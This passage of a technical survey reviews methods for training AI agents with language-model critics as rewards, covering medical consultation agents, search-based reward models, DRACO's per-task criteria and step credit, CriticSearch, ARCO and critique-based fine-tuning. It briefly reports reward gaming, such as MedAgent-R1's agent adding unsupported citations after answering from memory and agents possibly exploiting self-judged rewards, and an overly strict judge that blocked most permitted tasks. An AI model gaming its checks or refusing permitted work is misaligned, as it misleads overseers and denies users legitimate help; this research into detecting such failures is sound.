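Here "management" means the treatment plan and its urgency, and "intake" means taking the patient's history. The penalty $P$ can reach 3. A dangerous recommendation, such as opioids for a patient who is hiding an addiction, loses 3 points, and inventing clinical information loses 2. GRPO then uses this one number for the entire consultation.

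On 200 new cases, the score for overall management rose from 3.98 to 4.52 out of 5. On another 200, in which the patient was deliberately difficult or misleading, the agent missed warning signs in 31.5% of cases, down from 45.5%. The training judge also produced these scores, so Liévin and colleagues regard them mainly as proof that the agent learned to raise its reward. Their best evidence is a blind comparison in which clinicians preferred the trained agent's consultations in 87.6% of 97 cases. A critic with a case file can evidently train a multi-step agent on work that ordinary code could not grade. It is less clear whether the critic needed the file, since the report has no comparison with a judge that saw only the transcript. The same model wrote the files and graded the consultations, so the judge could easily miss a medical error in a file.

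The study used clinical guidelines only in testing. On a benchmark of repeat visits, the grader received the relevant guideline documents, and the agent's score for following them rose from 84.2% to 86.7%. Its score for reasoning about treatment rose from 80.1% to 88.4%. Perhaps guideline-following improved less because no critic had checked it in training, though it also started higher.

*DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives its medical agent feedback more often. A language model scores every turn of the consultation on eight scales, one of which measures agreement with standards that experts supplied for the case. An unsafe reply earns −1 regardless of its other qualities. At the end, the agent also earns 1 for a correct diagnosis, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one.

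### Facts the critic looks up itself

When nobody has prepared the right text, the critic can search for it. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to do this. The model receives a question and two long answers, searches Wikipedia, arXiv papers or the medical database PubMed, and then picks the better answer. It chooses how many searches to run, up to a limit.

Hu and colleagues made their training pairs without human labels. A language model wrote a question from a document and answered it twice, once with the document and once without, and they treated the answer written with the document as the better one. They trained the reward model with GRPO on about 27,000 such pairs. They rewarded it for choosing the better answer and added a bonus for using the right search tool, but only when its choice was correct. Without the bonus, the model searched too little, and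 when they rewarded searching even after wrong choices, it searched far too much.

The table shows how often different judges picked the better answer on new questions of the same kind. A coin toss would score 50%.

| Judge | Wikipedia | Scientific | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no search | 70.0% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 76.4% | 58.6% | 53.4% |
| RM-R1 (7B), further trained on the same pairs, no search | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% |
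| OpenReward (7B) | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |

Search helped GPT-4o in all three domains, but a model trained to search gained far more from it. RM-R1 is the most informative comparison because it is the same size as OpenReward and learned from the same pairs. However, the labels record which answer was based on the document, not which one an expert would call correct, and the search tools cover the kinds of text the questions came from. On two established benchmarks with other kinds of questions, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, compared with 78.1% for a rival without search.

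OpenReward brought modest gains as a source of training data. Hu and colleagues used it to pick preferred and rejected answers, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the pairs. The model's average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks rose from 45.9% to 48.0%, compared with 47.1% when RM-R1 picked the answers. OpenReward fully qualifies as an evidence-gathering judge, but in this study they tested it on finished answers, not trajectories.

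When an agent operates a computer or phone, the fact its critic is missing is often the state of the device. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* reports that a critic that collects evidence of that state gives more precise rewards than one that reads only the log, and that agents trained on those more precise rewards succeed more often.

The agent can also find the evidence itself, and the checker then tests whether that evidence supports the agent's claims. In *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026), a medical agent searches guidelines, drug information and research abstracts, then writes a list of claims with citations and an answer. After initial training on example trajectories, 16.5% of its claims had no citation or cited a source that did not support them. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6% but also raised the share of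 unsupported claims to 31.8%. The agent had learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards.

The remedy was to give credit for a correct answer only when each claim followed from a passage cited for it. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy stayed at 75.1%. The checker is a small classifier that predicts whether one text implies another, so it is much narrower than a reviewing critic. Because the agent chose the evidence, it could exploit the check by attaching many passages to a claim so that one was more likely to support it. The reward therefore penalizes each search.

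### Information hidden from the agent

The effect of hiding a text from the agent depends on whether the text determines the reward or only helps to predict it. Prediction is the job of a value function. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, gave value functions information that the policy could not see, such as the correct answer. The advantage of the token at position $t$ becomes

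$$A_t = R - V(h_t, z)$$

where $R$ is the final reward, $h_t$ is everything in the policy's context so far, and $z$ is the hidden information. The reward itself does not change. Nor does the hidden information bias the update, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens $y$ add up to 1:

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid h_t)\, V(h_t,z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid h_t) = V(h_t,z)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid h_t) = 0$$

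This holds as long as $z$ does not depend on which token the policy picks next. A fixed reference answer meets this condition, but later feedback on the same attempt does not. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) proves a similar result for hidden information about the state of the environment. Better predictions only make the updates less noisy. The largest gain in the four *Le Critique* experiments came in Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn and the value function had access to the solved grid.

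Giving a critic the answers can still hurt performance in practice. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gave a value function the reference answers to mathematics problems. Training rewards rose faster, but scores on a separate mathematics competition peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting to a small set of problems.

With a reviewing critic, the hidden text helps determine $R$. A different passage can produce a different reward and so teach different behaviour, which makes errors in the text far more harmful than they would be in a value function. Hiding the text can also make the reward unfair. If a passage in the Los Alamos collection gives a melting point that the model has never learned, the model can earn that mark only by guessing. Bhattarai and colleagues hope that their model picks up general habits, such as precision and attention to limitations, and the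 outside benchmarks partly support this. But the same reward could teach a model to state specific figures whether or not it knows them.

The medical consultations largely avoid this difficulty, because the agent can uncover much of the hidden information by asking, so hiding the file rewards good questions. A rulebook, however, should be shown to the agent, because its rules may change. A refund agent that had to infer the 30-day limit from its rewards would keep applying it after the rule changed, whereas one with the rulebook in its prompt can learn to look up the limit.

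### Agents trained against a rulebook, guideline or procedure

Few published systems train a multi-step agent with a critic that checks against a rulebook, clinical guideline or operating procedure. In customer service, usually only the agent gets the rulebook. *MAD-OPD* (2026) describes τ²-bench as still working this way, with grades that depend only on the final database. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on τ-bench with rewards for each turn, but they designed those rewards themselves and adjusted them after studying the agent's attempts. Their first, naive rewards lowered the agent's performance by up to 14 percentage points. According to an overview in *SOPRAG* (2026), work on operating procedures has mostly used them to guide or control agents.

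Several systems come close to reviewing trajectories against a knowledge source. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), GPT-5 writes a rubric for each task and a smaller model scores whole trajectories against it, but the rubric isn't based on a manual or rulebook. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents to deal with another party without giving away confidential information. One judge compares each reply with a stored list of protected facts, and another scores progress on the task and must quote its evidence. *AgentLTL* (2026) trains agents to follow procedures, but programmers write the procedures as coded constraints, such as requiring one tool to run before another.

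| Study | What does the checking | Text or rules it checks against | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liévin and colleagues | Language model | Patient file | Whole consultation |
| Lai and colleagues | Language model | Expert standards, correct diagnosis | Each turn and the diagnosis |
| *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* | Language model | Model-written rubric | Whole trajectory |
| *Loyal Agents* | Language models | List of protected facts | Each reply |
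| Chen, Zhang and Cai | Entailment classifier | Passages the agent found | Claims and their citations |
| *AgentLTL* | Code | Coded constraints | Sequence of tool calls |

The consultations in *ResidencyRL* are the closest match, since a language model reviews a long trajectory against a stored text. But that text is a patient file, which, like a reference answer, covers only one task. DoctorAgent-RL, another medical system, may be closer in this respect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) reports that DoctorAgent-RL's feedback covers compliance with a protocol as well as the diagnosis, though its consultations last at most ten turns.

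Murphy and Saenz's experiments show why an agent's procedure should be checked separately from its final decision. They built simulated clinical tasks in which code could compute the best possible sequence of questions. Agents rewarded only for the final decision often asked one question and then decided, which worked well enough on common cases but failed on rare, dangerous ones. In the diagnostic task, adding a reward for questions that reduced uncertainty improved decisions on new cases in all three training runs. The best sequence can't be computed exactly in real clinics, so a critic would have to judge the questions against a guideline instead.

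Reviewers that check an agent's actions as it works, without training it, suggest how such a critic might behave. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) added one to τ²-bench. Rule violations fell from 31% to 18% in its breakdown of failures, but errors of excessive talk rose by 17 points. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), a second language model judged every tool call against a written operating procedure in seven customer-service domains. It correctly blocked 98% of the tasks that the procedure forbade, but the agent then completed only 24% of the tasks that the procedure allowed. An agent that only had the procedure in its prompt scored 94% and 64% on the same measures. If a judge this strict supplied the reward, it would fail most good attempts and could teach the agent to refuse nearly everything.

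The same study also compiled the procedures into code that supervised the agent, which kept the completion rate close to that of an agent with no procedure. Exact written rules are the easiest to code, which may help explain why critics that check against operating procedures are rare.

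## Turning a verdict into a numerical reward

A critic's verdict affects the agent only when training code uses it to change the weights. Developers do this in three main ways, each of which demands more of the critic than the last. They can train the agent to imitate the attempts that the critic approves, which only requires the critic to recognise some of the good attempts. They can score each whole attempt and use the score as the reward, which requires the critic to rank attempts at the same task, including the bad ones. Or they can score the steps separately, which also requires the critic to find the actions that made an attempt good or bad.

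### Selecting attempts to imitate

*Training Agents with Weakly Supervised Feedback from Large Language Models* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used selection to improve tool-using agents over several rounds without expert examples or a programmatic check. In each round, the agent attempted each of 220 tasks five times. A larger model, Yi-34B, acted as the critic and rated the 1,100 attempts. The agent then learned to reproduce the top-rated 10%, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat data to prevent overfitting.

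After this training, an agent with 6 billion parameters answered 47.5% of 95 new questions correctly, up from 10.5%. It scored higher than the model that had judged it, which got 43.2%, and came within four questions of GPT-4. However, the critic was lenient. When people checked 100 of the attempts it had rated, they found that 15 of the 50 it passed had failed, while it had rejected only one real success. Gong and colleagues kept only the highest-rated attempts so that the agent would copy fewer of these false passes. Their study tests a critic that reads whole trajectories, but it does not test the use of a knowledge source.

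*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) gave the critic hints about what success would look like, such as a repository containing a new file with a certain name. Gemini 3 Pro explored six websites, invented 3,000 tasks and wrote the hints. It then attempted the tasks without the hints and used them to judge the attempts. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the 2,322 approved attempts solved 41.5% of 381 test tasks from the WebArena benchmark, up from 31.0% before training. Training on all the attempts, approved or not, raised the score to only 37.0%, so filtering added about 17 solved tasks.

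The hints themselves seem to have mattered less. In a smaller comparison, with 600 attempts in each training set, the model solved 37.8% of the tasks with hints and 35.4% without, a difference of nine tasks. Lù and Reddy credit part of that difference to the invented user personas behind the tasks. They did not measure how often the judge passed failed attempts.

Selecting whole attempts also wastes the good steps in failed ones. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) examined 20 coding-agent trajectories by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps in failed ones were mistakes. They had Claude 4 Sonnet label every step of 5,000 failed attempts, then trained a smaller model on them. The model saw the steps labelled harmful but was not trained to produce them, so it could still learn how to recover from an error.

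| Training examples | Tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| 5,000 successful attempts | 30.9% |
| The same plus 5,000 failed attempts | 28.5% |
| The same plus 5,000 failed attempts, harmful steps masked | 32.2% |

The gain over using only successful attempts is small, and Claude's step labels were poor. They agreed with human labels on 58.6% of 444 steps and identified only 28% of the harmful ones. When Slinko and colleagues also masked "harmful" steps in the successful attempts, the result fell to 29.4%, perhaps because many of those labels were wrong. Slinko and colleagues relied on unit tests to identify failed attempts.

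### One score for a whole trajectory

Reinforcement learning can use bad attempts as well as good ones. The simplest method is to give the critic's overall score to GRPO as the reward, as Liévin and colleagues did with medical consultations. All tokens in a trajectory then share one advantage, which becomes less informative about any one action as the trajectory gets longer.

Suppose an attempt involves 20 decisions, each with a 5% chance of going wrong, and one mistake ruins the attempt. About 36% of attempts succeed. A correct order look-up is part of a failed attempt 62% of the time, so training discourages it more often than it encourages it. Training still encourages it on average, because attempts with a correct look-up succeed 37.7% of the time, compared with 35.8% for all attempts. But that difference of 0.019 is small relative to the reward's standard deviation of 0.48, so detecting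 it takes a great many attempts.

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) found contradictory credit in the updates of a small model trained with GRPO on simulated household tasks. The same correct action was rewarded or penalised depending on what the agent did later. The model succeeded on 76.7% of tasks that take four steps or fewer, but only 53.5% of those that take more than seven. Longer tasks are also harder, so poor credit may not explain the whole drop.

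GRPO's baseline makes the problem worse. The update at a given step is least noisy when the baseline is close to the reward the agent can expect from that point on. GRPO uses the group's average reward for every step, which is roughly what the agent could expect at the start. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) points out that this baseline works for single answers but becomes inaccurate late in a long interaction. Once the refund agent has misread the delivery date, for example, it can expect a low score. GRPO still compares the final score with the average for the task, so it penalises everything the agent writes afterwards, including an accurate summary of the order.

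### How DRACO writes its criteria

Step credit means dividing the verdict on a trajectory among the steps responsible for it. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and IBM, presents a way to do this. Its training is outcome-blind, meaning that it never uses any signal of whether the task truly succeeded. The agent attempts a task six times, and then the critic, GPT-5.4, does five jobs.

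1. It reads the agent's instructions and proposes up to 15 criteria for the task.
2. It reads each attempt and adds criteria for what that attempt got wrong or left out.
3. It merges the proposals into one list of at most 24 and removes overlaps, so that one mistake does not count twice.
4. It marks each attempt on each criterion as pass, fail or not applicable.
5. It names the steps responsible for each verdict.

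This takes about 20 calls to the critic for each group of six attempts. Code then drops every criterion that no attempt failed, because a criterion that all attempts pass cannot separate them. If attempt $i$ passes $p_i$ of the remaining criteria and fails $f_i$, its reward is

$$R_i = \frac{p_i - f_i}{p_i + f_i}$$

The reward ranges from −1 to 1. Both counts exclude criteria that do not apply, so an attempt gets no credit for them. GRPO then turns the six rewards into advantages as usual.

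Most of the criteria are specific to one task and could not appear in a list written for all tasks. For example, when the user asked the agent to follow the artists of all the indie songs in their playlists, one criterion was that the agent used only the user's own playlists.

DRACO's critic has no stored documents. Its instructions require criteria that a judge can check from the trajectory, without outside search or domain knowledge that the agent could not access. The study therefore tests reviewing whole trajectories but not using a separate knowledge source. A critic like this could apply the shop's 30-day limit only if the rulebook was in the agent's prompt or the agent had looked it up.

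### Dividing the score among the steps

A step in DRACO is one turn by the agent. Let $p_j$ and $f_j$ be the numbers of passed and failed criteria for which the critic named step $j$. The quality of the step is the share that passed:

$$Q_j = \frac{p_j}{p_j + f_j}$$

A step that the critic never named gets the average quality of the named steps. The weight of each step depends on whether the attempt as a whole did better or worse than the group's average:

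$$w_j = \begin{cases} Q_j & \text{if } A \ge 0 \\ 1 - Q_j & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

In an above-average attempt, the good steps get most of the encouragement. In a below-average attempt, the bad steps get most of the blame. If step $j$ has $n_j$ tokens and all the steps together have $N$, each token in step $j$ gets the advantage

$$a_j = A \cdot \frac{N\, w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

in place of $A$. Multiplying by $n_j$ gives the total for the step, and adding up the steps gives

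$$\sum_j n_j a_j = A N \,\frac{\sum_j w_j}{\sum_k w_k} = A N$$

GRPO would also distribute a total of $AN$ over the same tokens, so the formula only moves credit between steps. A step's total does not depend on its length, so the agent cannot get more credit for a good step by padding it. Because no weight is negative, a step's update never has the opposite sign to the attempt's advantage. A mistaken critic can still assign credit to the wrong step, but it cannot make training discourage part of an attempt that scored above average.

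If all the weights are zero, the formula would divide by zero, and DRACO goes back to giving every token the same advantage.

### The refund example in numbers

Suppose the refund agent makes four attempts at the kettle task, and the critic ends up with four criteria.

| Criterion | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that the order belongs to the customer | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
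| Looks up the delivery date | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Refuses the refund | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Explains the 30-day limit | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| **Reward** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| **Advantage** | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

At least one attempt fails each criterion, so all four count. The second attempt passes three and fails one, so its reward is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.559, so the second attempt's advantage is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.559, or about 0.45.

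The second attempt has three steps. The agent checks the owner and the delivery date in 20 tokens, refuses the refund in 60 tokens without giving a reason, and closes the ticket in 20 tokens with a note that also gives no reason. The critic names step 1 for both checks, step 2 for the refusal, and steps 2 and 3 for the missing explanation. The qualities of the three steps are therefore 1, 0.5 and 0. Because the advantage is positive, these are also the weights, and they add up to 1.5.

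| Step | Tokens | Weight | Advantage per token | Total for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look-up | 20 | 1 | 1.49 | 29.8 |
| 2. Refusal without a reason | 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 14.9 |
| 3. Closing note | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For step 1, the calculation is 0.447 × 100 × 1 / (20 × 1.5) = 1.49. The totals add up to 44.7, the same as if all 100 tokens had received 0.447. The look-up gets most of the encouragement, and the closing note gets none. Although the critic found fault with the note, training does not discourage it, because the attempt as a whole was above average.

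In the third attempt, the agent looks up the date correctly and then promises a refund anyway. Under DRACO, the look-up has a quality of 1 and therefore a weight of 1 − 1 = 0, so the later steps receive all the blame.

### Results on AppWorld

Gandhi and colleagues tested DRACO on AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps, including Spotify and Venmo, that an agent operates by writing code. They trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on 90 tasks for 100 updates, each based on six attempts at 16 tasks. AppWorld's unit tests check whether a task succeeded. The researchers used these tests to score all the agents after training, but used them to train only one agent, for comparison.

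The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on AppWorld's standard test, AppWorld's harder test, and banking tasks from τ-bench. The harder test includes apps that were absent from training, and the agents had no training on the banking tasks.

| Training signal | Standard (168 tasks) | Harder (417 tasks) | Banking (97 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| True outcomes | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
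| Fixed rubric | 81.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| Fixed rubric with step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% | 18.7% |
| New criteria for each task, no step credit | 82.1% | 59.3% | 19.7% |
| DRACO (new criteria and step credit) | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |

Before training, GPT-5.4 read 720 attempts by the untrained agent and wrote the fixed rubric of 21 general criteria, such as not printing passwords. Agents trained on this rubric did about as well as the agent trained on true outcomes, which is the study's strongest evidence that a critic can replace a programmatic check. On the standard test, adding either new criteria or step credit alone gained at most one point over the fixed rubric, but adding both gained 4.2 points.

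DRACO and step credit may work better together because step credit needs both passes and fails within an attempt to tell good steps from bad, and DRACO produces more fails. In the critic's logs, the agents passed about 95% of the fixed criteria within roughly 25 updates, which left little to learn from. DRACO kept finding faults, so 27% of its verdicts were fails, compared with 5.5% for the fixed rubric. Step credit could not tell good steps from bad in 76% of attempts under the fixed rubric, compared with 48% under DRACO.

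When all the verdicts on an attempt agree, DRACO's formula gives every step the same total, regardless of its length. Tokens in short steps then receive larger updates than under ordinary GRPO. Some of the benefit of step credit could therefore come from this change in weighting rather than from finding the responsible steps. The study does not include an experiment that weights all steps equally and ignores the critic's citations, which would separate the two effects.

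The margins between trained agents are also uncertain. Gandhi and colleagues averaged three late checkpoints from each training run but did not repeat the runs, so the variation between runs is unknown. Even random rewards raised the score on the standard test to 74.0%, though this may be noise, since the untrained agent's score had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across evaluations.

DRACO's advantage shrinks on the harder test. An agent trained with it still beats the untrained agent by 11.8 points, but beats one trained on true outcomes by only 1.6 and one trained with the fixed rubric by 1.0. When success means solving a task in all three evaluation runs, the fixed rubric does better on the harder test (45.6% to DRACO's 43.9%), though DRACO is well ahead on the standard test (72.8% to 64.7%). New criteria for each task may teach the agent more about tasks like those in training than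 about unfamiliar apps.

Nobody has checked whether DRACO's critic names the right steps. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could improve even if the wrong steps got the credit. There is little evidence for each step, because the critic typically names a step for only one criterion, so most qualities are 0 or 1. Gandhi and colleagues also did not ask people whether the criteria describe good work, so an error that GPT-5.4 makes consistently would go unnoticed unless it lowered the test scores.

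### An agent that judges itself

Using GPT-5.4 as the critic cost $1,607 over the 100 updates, or about 17 cents per attempt. Gandhi and colleagues also tried using the agent's own model as the critic, which reduced the cost to $316. That model reasoned before each judgement and scored each attempt three times, and a criterion counted as passed only if it passed all three times.

This agent solved 81.1% of the standard tasks, 61.0% of the harder ones and 21.1% of the banking tasks. It matched or slightly beat the agent trained on true outcomes, without help from a stronger model or a programmatic check. But it was less consistent, solving only 36.9% of the harder tasks in all three evaluation runs, compared with 40.4% for the agent trained on true outcomes and 43.9% for DRACO with GPT-5.4.

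Gandhi and colleagues compared the two critics by giving the agent's model the scoring requests that GPT-5.4 had already answered during training. The two agreed on 89.4% of 60,689 verdicts, while a critic that passed everything would have agreed with GPT-5.4 on 72.0%. The agent's model passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, but failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had passed. The 30.4% is a false-pass rate only if GPT-5.4 was right, and there were no human labels to check this against.

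These figures come from an earlier version of the self-judge, which scored each attempt once without reasoning first, so the rate for the final version is unknown. Training with the earlier version gave worse results, especially on the harder test, where the agent solved 54.3% of the tasks.

The false-pass rate rose from 22.1% in the first quarter of training to 34.9% in the last. GPT-5.4 supplied the rewards in that run, so the agent cannot have been learning to fool its own model. Later checkpoints may have become more lenient, or the remaining failures may have been harder to spot. If the agent trained on its own verdicts, it could also learn to exploit them, which would raise the rate further.

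The agent's model was also worse at writing criteria than at applying them. It wrote only about a fifth of the criteria that GPT-5.4 wrote for the same attempts. When it merged the proposals, it kept an average of 15 criteria per task, compared with GPT-5.4's six, and many of the extra ones were criteria that every attempt passed. It might be cheaper to have a strong model write the criteria and the agent's model apply them. The Los Alamos group divided the work this way between two separate models, but Gandhi and colleagues did not train an agent with this setup.

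### A critic that knows the correct answer

DRACO's critic has to work out for itself what a good attempt looks like. *CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes this easier by giving its critic the correct answer. The agent answers questions that require several facts, using up to four Wikipedia searches. After each attempt, a critic with fixed weights reads the question, the whole trajectory and the correct answer. It labels each search turn Good if it brings the agent closer to useful information, or Bad if it is misleading or redundant.

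Let $r_t$ be 1 if turn $t$ is Good and 0 if it is Bad, and let $A$ be the usual GRPO advantage, based on whether the final answer is correct and in the right format. In the best-performing version, each token in turn $t$ gets

$$\tilde{A}_t = 0.25\,\frac{r_t}{\sum_u r_u + \varepsilon} + 0.75\,A$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The good turns share a fixed bonus, which is added to the ordinary advantage. Suppose only one search in a slightly below-average attempt is good, and $A$ is −0.3. That search gets 0.25 − 0.225 = 0.025, so training encourages it a little, while the bad searches get −0.225. DRACO would never encourage a step in a below-average attempt. The price is that CriticSearch does not conserve the total update, since every attempt with at least one good search gets the bonus.

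Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent using a critic of the same size. They repeated the experiment without the correct answer in the critic's prompt, which gives a rare direct measure of what a knowledge source adds. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on four benchmarks.

| Training signal | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
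| Final answer only | 41.8% | 40.0% | 18.7% | 40.8% | 35.3% |
| With critic, no correct answer | 44.9% | 40.7% | 19.2% | 41.6% | 36.6% |
| With critic and correct answer | 44.2% | 42.8% | 19.4% | 47.2% | 38.4% |

Letting the critic read the trajectory added 1.3 points on average, and giving it the reference answer added another 1.8. Most of the second gain comes from Bamboogle, and on HotpotQA the critic did slightly better without the answer. The results therefore offer modest support for giving critics a knowledge source, and they cover only the narrowest kind, a reference answer.

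The agents may also have gained from training for longer. When only the final answer was rewarded, training collapsed after about 400 of the 800 updates Zhang and colleagues had planned. They reported the last checkpoint before any collapse, so the comparison does not separate the effect of better credit assignment from that of more training.

On 20 trajectories, Gemini 2.5 Pro's step labels matched human labels about 80% of the time. Of the several label sources compared, the least accurate was labelling every search by whether the final answer was correct, which is in effect what ordinary GRPO does. Better labels did not always produce a better agent, though. The 30-billion-parameter critic matched human labels more often than the 7-billion-parameter one, but a 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 37.7% when trained with the larger critic and 38.4% with the smaller one. A 3-billion-parameter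 agent did benefit from the larger critic.

A model reviewing a finished attempt can only estimate what would have happened if the agent had searched for something else. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, recommends treating these estimates as proxies unless someone has checked them by returning to the same point in the attempt and trying the alternative. CriticSearch's labels have passed only a weaker test, agreement with people who read the same record.

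### Criteria trained together with the policy

Apart from the self-judge, the critics in DRACO and CriticSearch keep the same weights throughout training. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed critic falls behind as the agent's mistakes change. For example, the agent's typical mistake may change from not searching at all to searching for the wrong person. ARCO therefore trains a rubric model alongside the policy. For every action, the rubric model writes three criteria, scores the action on each from −1 to 1 and averages the scores to get a step score $s_t$.

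Nobody labels the steps. After each batch of attempts, training adjusts the rubric model to reduce

$$\Big(\sum_t s_t - R\Big)^2$$

where $R$ is 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was not. The step scores of a successful attempt should therefore add up to 1. A second term in the formula keeps the wording of the criteria close to that of the examples the rubric model first learned from, which GPT-5.4 wrote. Without it, the model could write meaningless criteria that happened to produce convenient scores.

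For each action, the policy learns from the sum of the step scores from that action onwards, minus the average of that sum at the same position in other attempts. This baseline changes with the step, which avoids the problem of using one average for a whole trajectory.

The sum rule does not determine the score of each step. In a successful attempt with three steps, scores of 1, 0 and 0 satisfy it as well as 0, 0 and 1. The rubric model has to infer which is right from patterns across many attempts and from what it learned at the start. The rule also requires the true outcome of every training attempt, so ARCO still needs a programmatic check or reference answers. The rubric model receives only the question and the agent's actions and search results, with no separate knowledge source.

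Tian and colleagues tested ARCO on three sets of questions that require several searches. The table shows how often agents based on Qwen3-4B gave exactly correct answers.

| Training signal | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.4% | 47.8% | 19.4% |
| Best rival method | 41.0% | 63.4% | 26.6% |
| ARCO | 42.8% | 65.2% | 27.4% |

ARCO also came first on all three sets with agents based on a small Llama model. But each set has only 500 test questions, so with Qwen3-4B its lead over the best rival is four to nine questions. The HotpotQA scores are not comparable with those of CriticSearch, because CriticSearch's agent searched all of Wikipedia, while ARCO's searched only a few paragraphs supplied with each question.

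The written criteria seem to help. When the rubric model gave scores without writing criteria first, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 42.8% to 39.8%, and when it used the same three criteria for every step, accuracy fell to 38.0%. Tian and colleagues also tested whether the criteria were specific to the action being judged. They showed another model the criteria and four actions from the same attempt, and asked which action the criteria were written for. It chose correctly between 42% and 55% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Many of the criteria could therefore have applied just as well to a different step.

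The rubric model can be very small. One with 0.6 billion parameters trained the agent as well as one with 4 billion, and one with 8 billion did slightly worse. A small model reduces the compute needed for each judgement, but ARCO judges every action, so the total compute grows with the length of the task. ARCO's agents made at most six searches per question, far fewer than the steps in a typical AppWorld task.

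## Training on written critiques instead of scores

If the refund agent misreads the kettle's delivery date and approves the refund, a written critique can identify the misreading and include the 30-day limit and an instruction to refuse. A score of 0 contains none of this information, and step credit like DRACO's can show where the mistake happened but not why it was wrong or how to correct it.

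Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* argues that when attempts take a lot of resources to run, explaining each verdict adds relatively little and can make many attempts unnecessary. The lab's own method uses the explanations to rewrite texts such as prompts, and doesn't change the agent's weights. Neither do the advisers that Polezhaev and colleagues train. Using critiques to change the weights is harder, because GRPO multiplies a gradient by a numerical advantage, which a sentence can't replace. Most methods therefore train the agent to write either the critique itself or a better attempt produced using the critique.

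*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026), a survey, ranks training methods by how much of the feedback's wording they keep. Keeping all of it preserves the most information, but the model may learn to follow even incorrect critiques. According to the survey, no theory yet explains when written feedback works better than scores.

### Learning to write the critique

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, trained agents to explain their own mistakes. Their method, CAFT, has four steps.

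1. The agent attempts each training task 16 times.
2. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, acts as the critic and marks every turn right or wrong. For each wrong turn, it writes a critique and a corrected action.
3. Code turns each wrong turn into a training example. The example contains the conversation up to and including the mistake, then a fixed message that calls the last action incorrect and asks for an explanation and a better action.
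4. The agent learns to reply with the critic's critique and corrected action.

The agent also learns to repeat the turns that the critic marked right. Training reduces

$$-\sum_{\text{examples}} w \, \log p_\theta(\text{target} \mid \text{context})$$

where $w$ is 1 for wrong turns and 0.1 for right ones. After training, the agent works alone and nobody asks it to critique itself. Any improvement therefore means that learning to explain mistakes also changed how it acts.

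The table gives average success rates for four agents on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench and on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent has to buy an item that fits a request.

| What the agent learned to write after a mistake | τ²-bench | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 45.0% | 40.7% |
| Corrected action | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Critique | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Critique and corrected action | 57.1% | 62.0% |

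Training on critiques alone beat training on corrected actions alone for every agent on both benchmarks. The average lead was 5.0 points, or 3.1 without one unusually large gain on WebShop. However, a critique that names the broken rule often implies the right action, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of explaining an error from the effect of showing how to correct it. Critiques may also help because they give the agent more text to learn from.

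The study's critic could see reference actions, details of the simulated customer and the evaluation criteria, all hidden from the agent. Removing this information lowered the average success rate of the three smaller agents on τ²-bench from 53.0% to 45.5%. Replacing the critic's detailed instructions about what counts as a mistake with minimal ones lowered it by only 2.7 points. This is good evidence that a critic needs something to check the agent's work against, but the hidden information was specific to each task, like a reference answer, so a general manual might help less.

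Training the smaller agents to copy the larger model's own attempts left them worse than before on WebShop, because they kept searching until they ran out of turns. But on τ²-bench, it beat CAFT for two of the three agents.

### Success that depends on the critique

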